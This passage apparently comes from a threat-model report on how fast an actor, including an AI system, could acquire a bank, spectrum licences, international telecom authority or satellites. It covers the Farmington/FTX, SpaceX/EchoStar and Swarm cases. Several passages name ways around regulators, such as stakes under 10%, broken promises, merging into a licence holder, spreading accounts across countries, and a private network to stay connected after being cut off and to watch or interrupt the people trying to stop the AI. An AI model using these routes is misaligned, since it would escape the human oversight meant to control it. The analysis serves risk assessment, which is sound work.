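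FTX was also a customer of the bank. Sagalow found that the money the government seized in January 2023 came to more than three-quarters of the $64.6 million in deposits that Farmington held at the end of 2022. A year earlier, the bank's total assets were $18 million. Supervisors could have seen deposits arriving on this scale in the bank's quarterly financial reports, but the reports would not have shown who was behind the accounts.

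The regulators had foreseen the main danger, a move into crypto, and had written their conditions against it, but they did not stop the move while it was happening. In 2022 the bank signed a non-binding memorandum with another company, promising to help build the computer systems for issuing stablecoins to the public in return for half of the fees for creating or redeeming certain coins. It then took what the regulators called material steps to carry out the plan. In October 2022 it announced a stablecoin partnership with a company called Fluent Finance in a press release, so by then the evidence was public.

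The enforcement order cites this memorandum as the breach of the June 2021 commitment not to change the business plan without going to the supervisors first. The regulators also set out the promises made by FBH and by Chalopin personally, but did not accuse either of breaking them. The order does not mention FTX or Alameda, as Axios' *Fed cracks down on bank with FTX ties* (2023) noted.

### How it came out

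FTX's bankruptcy filing in November 2022 listed an account of roughly $50 million at Farmington, a little-known bank, and the link led regulators to investigate. By then Alameda had been an investor in the bank's holding company for eight months. The bank gave up the Moonstone name in January 2023 and sent regulators a plan for leaving the digital asset business.

The Federal Reserve (2023) announced the action on 17 August, nine months after FTX collapsed and nearly three years after FBH won approval to buy the bank. The order restricted dividends and other payments out of the bank while it wound down. bankregblog doubts some press reports that regulators closed the bank, because Farmington had agreed three months before the announcement to sell its loans and deposits to Bank of Eastern Oregon. That sale closed on 31 August, and the Federal Reserve (2024) ended its action the following February,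 when Farmington no longer functioned as a bank.

Regulators may have privately pressed for the sale. Lawyers who spoke to Sagalow found the outcome extraordinary, because a bank that breaks this kind of promise normally gets a chance to put things right. One of them thought the real reason was the concentration in crypto.

In defence of the reviews, they gave the regulators something to enforce. Without the 2021 commitment, it might have been harder to punish the bank for the memorandum. The bank also closed in an orderly way, and another bank took on its deposits. Depositors were safe partly because the bank was so small and the government already controlled its largest accounts. For most of 2022, though, the regulators relied on Farmington's owners to keep their promises voluntarily.

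### Chopra's rule and its opponents

Chopra raised the case in April 2024, when he headed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and therefore sat on the FDIC's board. He blamed the Federal Reserve for letting Chalopin in, and argued that rules it had adopted in January 2020 had weakened its scrutiny of bank investors. He also accused Farmington of shopping for a regulator, because it replaced the FDIC as its main federal regulator by joining the Federal Reserve System. Even without that switch, he said, Alameda could have avoided FDIC review by buying into the holding company. The FDIC exempted such purchases whenever the Federal Reserve reviewed a notice for them.

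He proposed deleting the exemption, so that investors in the parent of an FDIC-supervised bank would have to notify both agencies. The proposal soon became part of a larger dispute about index funds, whose stakes in many banks were passing 10% while they promised to stay passive. Jonathan McKernan, another board member, offered a narrower plan to check that the largest fund managers kept those promises. Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, opposed both plans because he wanted more research, and neither could win a majority, according to American Banker's *FDIC proposes overhaul of Change in Bank Control Act notice process*.

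Chopra's version came back to the board in July 2024 and passed by three votes to two, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Hsu supported it this time because, as he explained in his *Statement at the FDIC Board Meeting* (2024), the text now committed the FDIC to work out a common approach with the other two agencies. The vote only opened the proposal to public comment, and the FDIC withdrew it in March 2025, after the change of government.

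Travis Hill, the FDIC's vice chairman in 2024, had voted against Chopra's plan. In his *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill* (2024), he agreed that regulators should check whether big fund managers were really passive. But he objected that the plan would make many other investors file the same notice twice and could discourage them from putting capital into banks. The FDIC's *Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices* (2025) gave those reasons for withdrawing the plan. The fund industry complained in the Investment Company Institute's *ICI Statement on FDIC Proposed Rule* (2024) that the agency had not clearly identified a problem. That is arguably true of index funds. Farmington was a problem, but index funds hardly caused it.

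I think the opponents had the better of the argument about this particular rule, for a reason they did not stress.

Deleting the exemption would not have given the FDIC a review of either Farmington deal. By statute, the FDIC had no say over the 2020 purchase because FBH was applying to become a holding company, as Chopra noted. Alameda bought its stake after the bank had left the FDIC's supervision, and at 9.9% the stake apparently led to no notice to anyone. The law firm Davis Polk observed in *FDIC proposes to expand its reach over some investments* that the proposal would have added a second review only where the Federal Reserve already required a notice. Another part of the plan came closer to addressing the problem by telling examiners to study how an investor and a bank actually deal with each other, whereas large funds had previously been able to certify their own passivity.

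Michelle Bowman, a governor of the Federal Reserve, told a conference in April 2023 that charter stripping harms local banking markets, and that investors do it because founding a bank is much more burdensome than buying one. She wanted to make founding simpler. Erebor opened in less than half the time that SmartBiz needed, so investors may already have less reason to buy a bank just for its charter.

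### Buying on behalf of someone else

For an AI, or for people working for it, buying a bank has one advantage over founding one, because the OCC wants at least five human organisers for a new bank, while a single company or trust can buy an existing one. Regulators would still judge the people who run the buyer and the source of its money, a test bunq failed. The shortest lawful route to control would be for an individual to buy a bank and promise to change nothing. That would take 60 days from a complete notice if the regulator used no extensions, and 180 at most.

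Regulators enforce such promises by penalising those who break them. Nothing physically prevented Farmington's managers from signing the memorandum, and an owner who needed a bank for only a few months might not care what regulators did the following year. SmartBiz's conditions would be no harder to break, though its staff might object or report the breach.

Buying less than 10% is even quicker, because the buyer doesn't have to notify a regulator first. How much influence Alameda gained from its stake is unclear. Chopra said that investors were reshaping the business behind the scenes, but he did not distinguish Alameda's role from Chalopin's. An outsider can also gain leverage over a tiny bank without buying shares, since a customer who supplies three-quarters of the deposits can threaten to leave, and no one needs a licence to open a large account.

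The Farmington case became public because FTX went bankrupt for unrelated reasons. If FTX had survived, supervisors might have acted on the October 2022 press release or the sudden growth in deposits, or they might not have acted for some time. Owners who do the same thing and are never caught do not appear in any record, so this one case cannot show how often it happens. A hidden owner who wanted to move billions would also have to explain why such a small bank was suddenly handling that much money.

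## Buying radio spectrum: SpaceX and EchoStar

A company can sell phone service over another company's mobile network, but to run its own it needs radio frequencies that no one else uses in the same area. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, issues licences for those frequencies and must approve any sale of a licence. In September 2025 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite internet company, agreed to buy licences for a nationwide block of frequencies from EchoStar, a satellite television and wireless company, for $17 billion. The FCC approved the sale 236 days after the companies applied. During the wait SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI, so the licences will go to a group that also builds AI.

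### Why exclusive frequencies are scarce

Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. In its FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the sale, the agency found that satellite beams and ground towers can't serve one spot on the same frequencies for this reason. Transmitting with more power helps less than one might expect. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the most data a channel can carry, C, depends on its bandwidth B and on the ratio of signal to noise:

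$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

If a signal is ten times as strong as the noise, doubling its power raises capacity by about 27%, while doubling the bandwidth at the same signal-to-noise ratio doubles capacity. Operators therefore pay for bandwidth, which they measure in megahertz (MHz), but the supply is limited. The FCC treats 385 MHz as about a third of the spectrum that is suitable and available for mobile service, which implies roughly 1,150 MHz for all operators.

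The FCC normally sells new mobile licences at auction. Bidders must disclose anyone who owns 10% or more of the bidding company, and each winner gets exclusive use of certain frequencies in a defined area. The licence comes with a *build-out duty*, which requires the holder to offer service by a deadline. For the frequencies that EchoStar sold, the holder had to cover at least 70% or 75% of the population in each area, depending on the band. A holder that misses the final deadline automatically loses the licence for that area and can't get it back.

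A founder can apply for a bank charter at any time, but a newcomer who wants exclusive frequencies must wait for an FCC auction or find a holder willing to sell. When the FCC (2026) announced the EchoStar approvals, its chairman, Brendan Carr, described auctions and private sales as the two parts of his policy and said he expected them to release about 300 MHz by the end of 2027.

### How a licence changes hands

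Section 310(d) of the Communications Act requires the FCC to consent before a licence passes to a new holder, and to judge the buyer as if it were applying for the first time. Staff check the buyer's citizenship, character, finances and technical ability, and whether the deal breaks any rule. They then weigh any harm to the public, mainly to competition, against benefits that the applicants have to prove. They can attach conditions, but if they still can't find that the deal serves the public interest, they must send it to a hearing.

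SpaceX passed the competition test easily, because it would hold at most 75 MHz in any local market and the FCC looks more closely only at holdings of 385 MHz or more. One objector, Frequency Forward, asked for a hearing on whether Musk's business in China put him under the influence of the Chinese Communist Party. SpaceX replied that it had disclosed every holder of 10% or more and that none was a Chinese citizen. The FCC found no evidence to justify a hearing. As in banking, owners of less than 10% mostly escape this part of the review.

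### Why EchoStar sold

EchoStar's subsidiary Dish had promised in 2019 to build a nationwide 5G network, as part of the settlement that let T-Mobile buy Sprint. By 2025 Dish had built part of the network. In May of that year EchoStar skipped an interest payment of about $326 million, and in June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was considering bankruptcy.

The FCC was also pressing EchoStar. According to Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026), SpaceX complained to the FCC that Dish "barely uses" its frequencies, and Carr then threatened to revoke the licences. The FCC under President Biden had agreed to give Dish more time to build its network, and Carr objected to that. EchoStar says it made its deals after Carr told it to sell or have its licences revoked, as Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum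 Sale* (2026) reports. EchoStar sold other frequencies to AT&T at the same time.

SpaceX had therefore helped make EchoStar willing to sell by complaining to the agency that would later review the purchase. Few applicants have that kind of influence, and the 236 days do not include the time SpaceX spent using it.

The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, wanted the FCC to take the frequencies back and auction them. The FCC answered that its rules allow a holder to sell these licences before building anything, and that EchoStar's licences were still active. EchoStar's construction deadlines had passed in June and October 2025, but it had filed notices of construction for some licences and asked for extensions on the rest.

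### From signing to approval

| Date | Event | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2025 | SpaceX and EchoStar sign the agreement | |
| 18 September 2025 | They apply to the FCC | 0 |
| 20 November 2025 | They file amended applications covering more frequencies | 63 |
| 8 January 2026 | Formal comment period closes | 112 |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX announces that xAI has joined it | 137 |
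| 12 May 2026 | FCC approves the sale | 236 |
| 30 November 2027 | Licences due to pass to SpaceX | 803 |

The amendment added as much as 15 MHz, for a total of about 65 MHz, and probably explains why later reports put the price at $19.6 billion. It also delayed the deal, because the FCC had already opened one round of comments and set another for the amended version, with replies due on 8 January.

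After that, the companies and the FCC's staff mostly negotiated. SpaceX was discussing its network plans with the staff by early March. It made its final commitments in a letter dated 11 May, one day before two FCC bureau chiefs approved the deal.

### Waivers, new duties and a fund for creditors

The FCC waived three rules for the sale. SpaceX does not have to build the ground network that the old licences required, because it plans to connect ordinary phones directly to satellites and add ground stations where it needs capacity. EchoStar can switch off its own network before the sale goes through without losing the licences, which a holder normally forfeits after 180 days without service. The companies have until 30 November 2027 to complete the transfer, instead of the usual 180 days.

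The objectors had a fair point about the first waiver. In 2024 the FCC had ruled that a licence holder can't count satellite coverage towards its build-out duty. The Rural Wireless Association argued that the agency should change that policy through a new rule, with public comment, rather than by excusing one buyer. The FCC replied that the 2024 decision did not rule out waivers, and that forcing SpaceX to build towers would defeat the purpose of the duty, which is to get the frequencies used.

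Instead of the old duty, SpaceX must meet technical targets two, four and nine years after November 2027. By the first deadline, outdoor users in 90% of each licence area must receive a signal about three times as strong as the noise and interference, at least 70% of the time. By the last, the signal must be ten times as strong as the noise and interference, 90% of the time. If SpaceX misses an early target, the final deadline comes a year or two sooner. If it misses the final targets in an area, it loses that licence. The FCC calls the conditions stringent, but the last deadline is in late 2036, eleven years after EchoStar's.

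The targets for data speed are modest too. Each satellite beam must at first carry 300 kilobits per second for every megahertz it uses to send data to phones. Of the 65 MHz, 25 are in bands that SpaceX plans to use only in that direction, so a beam using all 25 would need to carry about 7.5 megabits per second, shared among everyone it covers. SpaceX hopes for up to 150 megabits per second per user, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 15,000 Satellites for Starlink Mobile* (2026). The FCC could therefore let SpaceX keep the licences even if the service falls far short of that.

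The FCC also protected the firms that had helped build EchoStar's network. Tower owners, fibre companies and builders complained that Dish had stopped paying them and that EchoStar would keep the sale money out of their reach. The FCC made both sales conditional on EchoStar putting $2.4 billion into a trust. A creditor with a court judgment, arbitration award or settlement can claim from the trust, but must give up the right to collect the same debt from EchoStar in other ways. The trust pays claims of up to $100,000 first, and claims for lost future rent must wait five years.

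Broadband Breakfast reported that EchoStar had set up the trust by late July 2026. By then Dish's wireless subsidiary was bankrupt, and tower companies worried that other creditors might get the money.

### Who was waiting for whom

The FCC's review took 236 of the 803 days between filing and the planned transfer. The companies chose most of the remaining 567 days, which they said they needed for approvals in other countries, an orderly handover and the construction of satellites. SpaceX can shorten the wait by paying more cash, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar Holding off on $138 Million Interest Payment* (2026). Until the transfer, SpaceX may use these frequencies only to test its satellites, according to Mediasat. It also needed a separate licence for the satellites, which it received in October 2026.

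AT&T put EchoStar's other frequencies into use much faster. It received special temporary authority right after announcing its purchase, and within weeks it was using some of the frequencies at 23,000 sites, according to the FCC. It completed the purchase in July 2026, 313 days after applying. Temporary permission was enough for AT&T to start because it already had towers, equipment and customers. A newcomer would have to build a network before the same permission was of much use.

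A company can also lease spectrum instead of buying it. SpaceX had already leased 10 MHz nationwide from T-Mobile to provide satellite service to T-Mobile's customers. A lease gives weaker control than ownership because it depends on the holder's goodwill, much as an account at a partner bank gives weaker control than one at the Federal Reserve.

American approval covers only the United States. A French telecoms union warned the FCC that the deal would give SpaceX a global monopoly, and the agency answered that SpaceX would have to ask each foreign regulator for permission before using these frequencies elsewhere. A company that wants a worldwide phone network must therefore wait for the slowest regulator or leave that country out.

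### xAI joins a licence holder

On 2 February 2026, four and a half months into the review, SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI. The FCC mentioned the purchase in one sentence of its description of SpaceX, calling the company a satellite and launch business that had "recently acquired" an AI and social media company. The approval included no conditions about AI. The test in section 310(d) covers who owns the buyer and whether the buyer is fit to hold a licence, so the buyer's AI systems would come up only if somebody argued that they affected the public interest. None of the objections the FCC discusses made that argument.

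When a licence holder buys an AI developer, the licences stay with the same company, so the FCC generally has no transfer to review. If xAI had bought SpaceX, it would have needed the FCC's consent for the change of control. An AI company that wanted communications licences could therefore avoid an application by selling itself to a company that has them, provided its owners were willing to become part of that company.

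SpaceX is an unusually well-placed parent company. It reported more than 10 million Starlink internet customers in February 2026, and it keeps adding spectrum. In October 2026, SatNews' *SpaceX Acquires Grain Management’s 800 MHz Spectrum Portfolio* reported a further spectrum purchase, intended for a standalone mobile carrier. That deal still needed regulatory approval, according to CoinGape's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Wins FCC Approval to Launch 15,000 Starlink Mobile Satellites*. The FCC has also let Starlink take over three licences from a subsidiary of Tristar License Group, according to Law360's *FCC Approves Starlink's Bid To Take Over Tristar Licenses*.

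None of this gives xAI's models any control over the network. SpaceX's managers run it, and an AI would gain control only if they gave it that job or if it got into the systems unnoticed. The FCC would probably not review either event, because the licence holder would not change.

### Carrying international traffic

Companies that carry calls and data across the American border for the public need a different licence. Section 214 of the Communications Act requires them to get the FCC's authority first, whether they own cables or only resell another carrier's international service. The wait can be short for an applicant with American owners. The Instructional Telecommunications Foundation, a Colorado non-profit controlled by five US citizens, applied to resell international service on 15 April 2026 and received authority on 24 June, 70 days later, according to the FCC's *International Authorizations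 Granted* (2026).

Foreign ownership slows approval. If a foreign person or company holds 10% or more, the FCC may refer the application to a committee of security agencies known as Team Telecom. The Justice Department chairs it, and the departments of Homeland Security and War take part. The committee worked informally until an executive order gave it a fixed procedure in 2020, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It has 120 days for a first review and can add a second assessment of 90 days. It usually recommends that the FCC approve the application on condition that the company complies with a written security agreement.

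| Applicant | Request | Filed | Outcome | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Telecommunications Foundation | Resell international service | April 2026 | Granted June 2026 | 70 |
| Crown Castle Fiber | Transfer authority to a partly foreign-owned buyer | May 2025 | Granted June 2026 | 405 |
| Smarteletec | Resell international service | July 2023 | Granted June 2026 | 1,071 |
| Telecom Italia Sparkle | Change of control | December 2025 | First review due to end 26 November 2026 | 357 by then |

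The real wait can be much longer than the 120 days allowed for the committee's first review. Sparkle, an Italian carrier, applied on 4 December 2025, but the committee told the FCC only in late July 2026 that it was reviewing the group's applications. The first review was due to end on 26 November, according to the FCC's *Non Streamlined International Applications/Petitions Accepted For Filing* (2026). The clock therefore started about 237 days after filing, presumably once the committee had the information it wanted. A second assessment of 90 days would bring the total to 447 days. These applications stay pending until the FCC acts, so foreign buyers can't treat silence as consent.

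Smarteletec, a small Spanish company, waited almost three years to become a reseller, but it caused much of the delay itself. In November 2023 the committee recommended dismissing the application because the company had not fully answered its questions. In May 2025 the FCC wrote to ask whether Smarteletec still wanted the licence. The company said it did, and the FCC referred the application to the committee again that September.

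Approval took 279 days from that second referral. Smarteletec had by then agreed to the security conditions. An applicant, human or AI, could have avoided the first two years by answering the questions promptly, but would still have waited most of a year for the agencies.

Buying a company that already has section 214 authority doesn't avoid the committee's review if the buyer is foreign. Crown Castle's deal took 405 days, although the authority it was transferring dated from 2001 or earlier. American companies can face a review as well. T-Mobile's largest shareholder is German. The FCC said it would not decide on the company's fibre venture with the private equity firm Oak Hill until the security review ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Team Telecom Probes T-Mobile’s $2B Oak Hill Fiber Deal* (2026).

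The FCC does not like to cut off customers while it decides. When Rocco Commisso, who controlled the cable company Mediacom, died in January 2026, control of its telephone businesses changed without the usual prior approval. The FCC gave the businesses temporary permission to keep operating, at their own risk, while it considered the transfer.

### Breaking a promise to Team Telecom

Marlink, a satellite communications company, signed a security agreement when its owner changed in 2022. It promised to notify the Justice Department before giving foreign employees access to American customers' information or communications infrastructure. In January 2026 the FCC announced that Marlink had failed to notify the department in time about at least 186 such employees. It was the first case of its kind. Marlink agreed to pay $175,000 and follow a 36-month compliance plan, Pillsbury reports.

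That comes to about $940 per employee, which is cheap for a company that wants to avoid waiting for vetting. The FCC could also have ended the company's authorisation for breaking the agreement. The case came to light when Marlink asked in May 2024 for permission to admit several more foreign staff, and the Justice Department wondered about the earlier ones. If Marlink had not asked, the breach might have gone undetected for longer.

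Marlink's agreement was about foreign employees. A rule written that way could miss an AI agent with the same access to customers' data, because the agent is not an employee and has no nationality. To keep the agent out, the agencies might have to read the rule more broadly or write a new one.

### What needs no licence

Most of the communication an AI would want requires no licence. Internet providers need licences for some of what they do, but anyone can buy internet access, rent a server or send encrypted messages without one. Opening an internet account may take minutes. Copies of an AI on different continents could exchange plans, software and instructions over ordinary connections, and encryption would keep the providers from reading them.

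Wi-Fi and Bluetooth use frequency bands where anyone may transmit without an individual licence if their device keeps within the technical limits, chiefly on power. Users have no right to protection from each other's interference, so these bands are better suited to networks covering a building or a campus than to national ones.

A company can also sell mobile service without owning any frequencies. Boost Mobile, EchoStar's phone brand, had 7.5 million subscribers in early 2026 and now runs largely on AT&T's network. Resellers like this need a contract with a network owner but no spectrum licence. To sell international service to the public, they do need section 214 authority, which Smarteletec was waiting for.

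Spectrum licences are enforced by penalties, so an unlicensed operator with a small transmitter that moves around might operate for some time before being stopped. A national phone network would be harder to hide, because its interference would affect licence holders who can locate the source and complain. It would also need landlords willing to host its towers and phones that support its frequencies. The FCC counted 272 devices on the market that work with one of the bands in the EchoStar sale, all made to shared industry standards.

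The licences therefore keep a newcomer from quickly owning a national mobile network or, if it has foreign owners, from carrying other people's international traffic. An AI seeking power could use its own network to keep its copies connected after other companies had cut them off, and to watch or interrupt the communications of people trying to stop it. The second use is more dangerous, and it is also the one that a licence review is less likely to catch if the AI is already working inside a company that passed its review years ago.

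If an AI only needs to reach people and machines, internet providers and hosting companies have more practical power over its communications than the FCC does, because they can close accounts they distrust. But they would first have to recognise which accounts belong to the AI, and an AI with accounts at dozens of companies in several countries would lose only those that somebody found.

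## Satellites: the licence and Swarm's launch without one

Unlike someone with an unlicensed transmitter on the ground, a satellite operator needs a rocket. Only a few companies and governments have rockets, so in principle they could enforce licensing by refusing to carry unlicensed satellites. But in January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies got four satellites into orbit a month after the FCC had refused to license them. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company to launch satellites without permission from any government regulator.

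### Who has to agree to a satellite

An American operator needs the FCC's permission to deploy a satellite and transmit from it, and further permission for the ground stations that communicate with it. The FCC mainly aims to prevent radio interference, but it also reviews how the operator will avoid collisions and how its dead satellites will leave orbit.

Radio signals from orbit cross borders, so governments coordinate frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. An operator's government files the operator's plans with the ITU, and the operator must then reach agreement with those running foreign systems that might suffer interference. The ITU's rules require this for the frequencies Swarm uses to send messages up to its satellites.

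The rocket needs a separate licence, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues in the United States. Nobody at the launch site necessarily checks every permission, so the last party to look at a satellite's paperwork may be the launch company or a broker that books space on the rocket for small customers.

An operator can also seek a licence from another country's regulator. Under FCC guidance quoted by Teslarati, a satellite authorised by another government needs no FCC approval if all its ground stations are outside the United States.

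### Refused in December, in orbit in January

Swarm planned a network of tiny satellites to relay short messages for customers such as farms, transport companies and researchers. In April 2017 it applied for an experimental licence for its first four satellites, according to *FCC Reaches $900,000 Settlement in Unauthorized Satellite Launch Case* (2019), an article by ARRL, the American association of amateur radio operators. Each satellite was 10 cm square and 2.8 cm thick.

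The FCC refused the licence in December 2017 because it doubted that the Space Surveillance Network, the US military system that tracks objects in orbit, could reliably detect satellites so thin. Other operators would have had trouble avoiding satellites that the network couldn't detect. Swarm had fitted radar reflectors and GPS receivers to make them easier to track, but the reflectors worked at a frequency that none of the network's tracking radars used, according to The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018).

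| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | Swarm applies to fly four experimental satellites |
| December 2017 | FCC refuses |
| 12 January 2018 | An Indian rocket launches the four satellites |
| 7 March 2018 | FCC suspends Swarm's next permission |
| 24 August 2018 | FCC lets Swarm contact the four satellites, for tracking data only |
| December 2018 | Three redesigned satellites fly with FCC approval |
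| 20 December 2018 | FCC releases the $900,000 settlement |
| 21 December 2018 | Swarm applies for a full licence for 150 satellites |
| 17 October 2019 | FCC grants it |

The FCC learned of the launch only in March, according to In Compliance Magazine. According to the order that settled the case, the FCC's *Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), Swarm admitted the launch only after the agency had discovered it. Before it found out, the FCC had granted Swarm another temporary permission. On 7 March an FCC official, Serafini (2018), in *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, told the company that the agency was suspending this grant while it considered whether Swarm was fit to hold any licence. Swarm had planned to launch again in April with Rocket Lab.

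Nobody had hidden the satellites, and the head of LeoLabs, a private tracking company, said it had been following them automatically "even before we knew they were special". The Space Review complained that the agencies with data on objects in orbit were too separate from those that license them. That separation may be why the FCC's email came 54 days after the launch.

### Why the launch firms let it through

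Swarm had booked a place on an Indian space agency rocket through Spaceflight, an American broker. Spaceflight seems to have acted in good faith on what Swarm told it. Its president, Curt Blake, said he had always assumed that customers wouldn't launch if they couldn't get approval.

The timing made this assumption riskier. Swarm Technologies' *Exhibit A* (2018), a later filing with the FCC, gives delivery to the launch broker, Spaceflight, as one month before launch, so the satellites were due there at about the time the FCC refused the licence. To obey the FCC, Swarm would have had to withdraw them and lose its place on the launch. The Space Review suggested that brokers make it easier to rebook, so that customers have less reason to launch without a licence.

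Spaceflight would have learned of the refusal only from Swarm or by looking up the application. The company was a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, but nobody had made sure it knew of any misconduct.

After the news broke, the head of Rocket Lab said the company would not launch spacecraft without the relevant approvals, and Blake promised to improve Spaceflight's checks. On 12 April 2018, the FCC warned that it would penalise organisations for unapproved launches and that launch providers should be ready to remove unauthorised satellites from their rockets, according to SpaceNews. Spaceflight still accepted Swarm as a customer and arranged the December launch on a SpaceX rocket. It told GeekWire that Swarm had met all the requirements.

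### What Swarm paid, and what it got

Swarm admitted breaking the law and agreed to pay $900,000, or $225,000 per satellite. The settlement also covered unauthorised radio tests, some of them between weather balloons and ground stations. Swarm had to follow a compliance plan for five years and, for three years, send the FCC reports before its launches.

The FCC's enforcement staff had first negotiated a different sum, but other commissioners rejected it because they wanted a higher one. In *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, O'Rielly (2018) wrote that the final figure was probably too small to deter anyone, but he expected that the bad press would.

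The FCC could have held a hearing on whether Swarm was fit to hold any licence, which would have threatened its whole business. It decided not to unless important new evidence emerged. Swarm's application for 150 satellites is dated the day after the FCC released the settlement (Swarm Technologies, 2018).

The satellites that the FCC eventually licensed were 11 cm square and 2.8 cm thick, as thin as the ones it had refused. By then the unlicensed four had been in orbit for 21 months. Swarm had told the FCC in June 2018 that the military network was tracking them by normal means without any gaps, a claim that LeoLabs' experience supports. The illegal launch may therefore have produced the best evidence that the design was safe. If so, Swarm gained that evidence as well as two months of unlicensed testing by breaking the rule, and O'Rielly was right to doubt the fine.

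Other penalties have been much smaller. A buyer of a company that holds a satellite licence needs the FCC's consent, as SpaceX did to buy spectrum licences from EchoStar. R2 Space transferred control of its satellite licence to Meta Aerospace without that consent, and settled for $8,000 and a compliance plan, according to the FCC.

### The licence that took 300 days

The FCC's *Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2019), the order granting Swarm's full licence, gives the dates of the main stages of the review. The FCC took 70 days to open the application to public comment. Objectors then had 31 days, until 1 April 2019, and Swarm answered them within two weeks. The FCC took another 185 days to decide.

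The main objector was ORBCOMM, the only other company with a working satellite system of this kind in the same frequencies. It argued that it was protected from interference across the whole band that Swarm wanted for its uplink, and that Swarm had to use sharing methods that an earlier group of applicants had agreed in the 1990s. The FCC found that ORBCOMM was allowed to use the parts of the band Swarm had asked for only until someone else started using them, and that the 1990s agreement bound only the companies that had made it.

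SpaceX also told the FCC that Swarm had understated the risk of collisions, partly because its calculations left out the antennas, and Swarm had to send in more material.

### The rules of July 2026

On 22 July 2026 the FCC voted to replace its satellite rules, Part 25, with new ones, Part 100. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) calls the new process a "licensing assembly line". Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 2)* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the time limits.

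| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| FCC accepts the application as complete or lists what is missing | 30 days | 30 |
| Public notice, during which objections are due | 15 days | 45 |
| Applicant and others answer any objections | 10 days | 55 |
| Objectors reply | 5 days | 60 |
| FCC tells the applicant what is holding up a decision | 60 days from the end of the notice | 105 |

If the FCC takes the full 30 days for its completeness check and nobody objects, it can grant a licence on day 45. If someone objects, the exchange of filings ends on day 60. The minimum could be shorter, because the FCC may finish the check early, or longer where a statute requires more notice. An applicant whose papers are incomplete usually gets 30 days to fix them, and the FCC dismisses the application if the applicant doesn't.

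If the FCC hasn't decided by day 105, it must give the applicant its reasons, but it can then take as long as it likes. At the new pace, Swarm would have answered its objectors on day 55 instead of day 115, saving 60 of its 300 days. Another 185 days passed after Swarm's answer, and the new rules set no deadline for a decision.

The FCC hopes to shorten that later stage by presuming that an application serves the public interest if it complies with the rules. Applicants certify compliance point by point, and staff concentrate on exceptions such as waiver requests, foreign ownership and frequencies shared with the federal government. Applicants can also have their ownership details checked before they have a satellite to propose.

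The FCC may issue a conditional grant when something outside its control is holding up a licence. An operator that still has to coordinate with federal or commercial users of one band can start work in its other bands. Swarm would have gained little from this, because federal users shared all the frequencies it wanted.

An operator can also get a licence before it submits its plan for limiting orbital debris. But it must submit the plan at least six months before the satellite is fitted to a rocket, and it can't launch until the FCC approves the plan. So the operator gets its licence sooner but may not start operating any earlier.

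The FCC has adopted Part 100, but Part 25 applies until the new rules take effect, and Greenberg Traurig still described Part 25 as current in August. The delay between adoption and effect can be long. The FCC adopted rules for small satellites in August 2019 that took effect only in 2020, and when its 2025 reform took effect that September, it delayed several sections indefinitely. An example in the new order involves applications filed in 2027, so the FCC presumably expects to be using Part 100 by then.

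The agency has already become faster under the old rules. Its chairman said in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) that it had halved its backlog of approvals. The 300 days that a licence took in 2019 may therefore overstate how long an applicant would wait now.

### Does presumed approval weaken the check?

NASA objected to letting applicants postpone the debris plan. It worried that satellites would be harder to change late in the design, and that operators would follow the wording of the rules but not their purpose. It wanted the FCC to allow the delay only by special waiver. TechFreedom, a think tank, warned that companies might abuse conditional grants and asked the FCC to make clear that companies holding them proceed at their own risk.

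The FCC adopted TechFreedom's point. It answered NASA that it can refuse a conditional grant, that only designs within its fixed safety limits qualify, and that six months is longer than some of its current reviews take. This is a fair answer for honest applicants, but the system relies more than before on applicants certifying truthfully, and staff will presumably spend less time on claims that look unproblematic. In 2017, staff examined and rejected Swarm's claims about its reflectors.

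Outsiders also have less time to object, 15 days compared with 31 in Swarm's case, and they need the FCC's permission to raise anything later. SpaceX raised its point about the antennas on the last of those 31 days. Rivals with good software can perhaps read an application faster now, but someone still has to decide to read it.

Staff may now ask applicants only about matters covered by a rule or other legal authority, according to Greenberg Traurig. Ownership is covered, so staff will still question foreign buyers. To ask whether an AI was directing the satellites, an official would need to find a rule that made the question relevant.

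### Supply before launch, penalty afterwards

The satellite licence can stop a launch only if someone in the launch chain asks to see it. In January 2018 nobody effectively checked whether Swarm had one, and the FCC could only impose penalties afterwards. Since April 2018, a group without a licence has probably found it much harder to book a place on a rocket through an American broker. It could still try forged papers, which a careful broker would catch by checking with the FCC, or look for a launch company that doesn't ask. A company that launches its own satellites, as SpaceX does, has no outside launch firm to refuse it, although it still needs the FAA's licence for the rocket.

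After launch, the FCC can't switch a satellite off. It could fine Swarm, suspend its other permissions and threaten its future licences, which mattered because Swarm wanted to do business in the United States. Swarm expected its first satellites to stay in orbit for four and a half to five years. An operator that did not care about American licences could have used them for that long from ground stations abroad, unless another government intervened.

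The four satellites would have been of little use to an AI. They passed over Swarm's two American ground stations about four times a day, which is enough for relaying short messages. Like a ground network, satellites would help an AI mainly if internet providers had cut it off, and it would need many of them for a service that works all day. Swarm wanted 150 in orbit and expected to launch 506 over 15 years to maintain that number, because such small satellites soon fall back to Earth. A group without a licence would have to get past the launch firms repeatedly, and the firms would know its name after the first launch.

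## Selling a drug: from first trial to approval

A drug company in the United States needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice, first to test a new drug on people and then to sell it. The tests supply the evidence for the second application. Approval to sell covers one product, made in a stated way and labelled for stated uses, so a company with ten approved drugs still has to apply for the eleventh.

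### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

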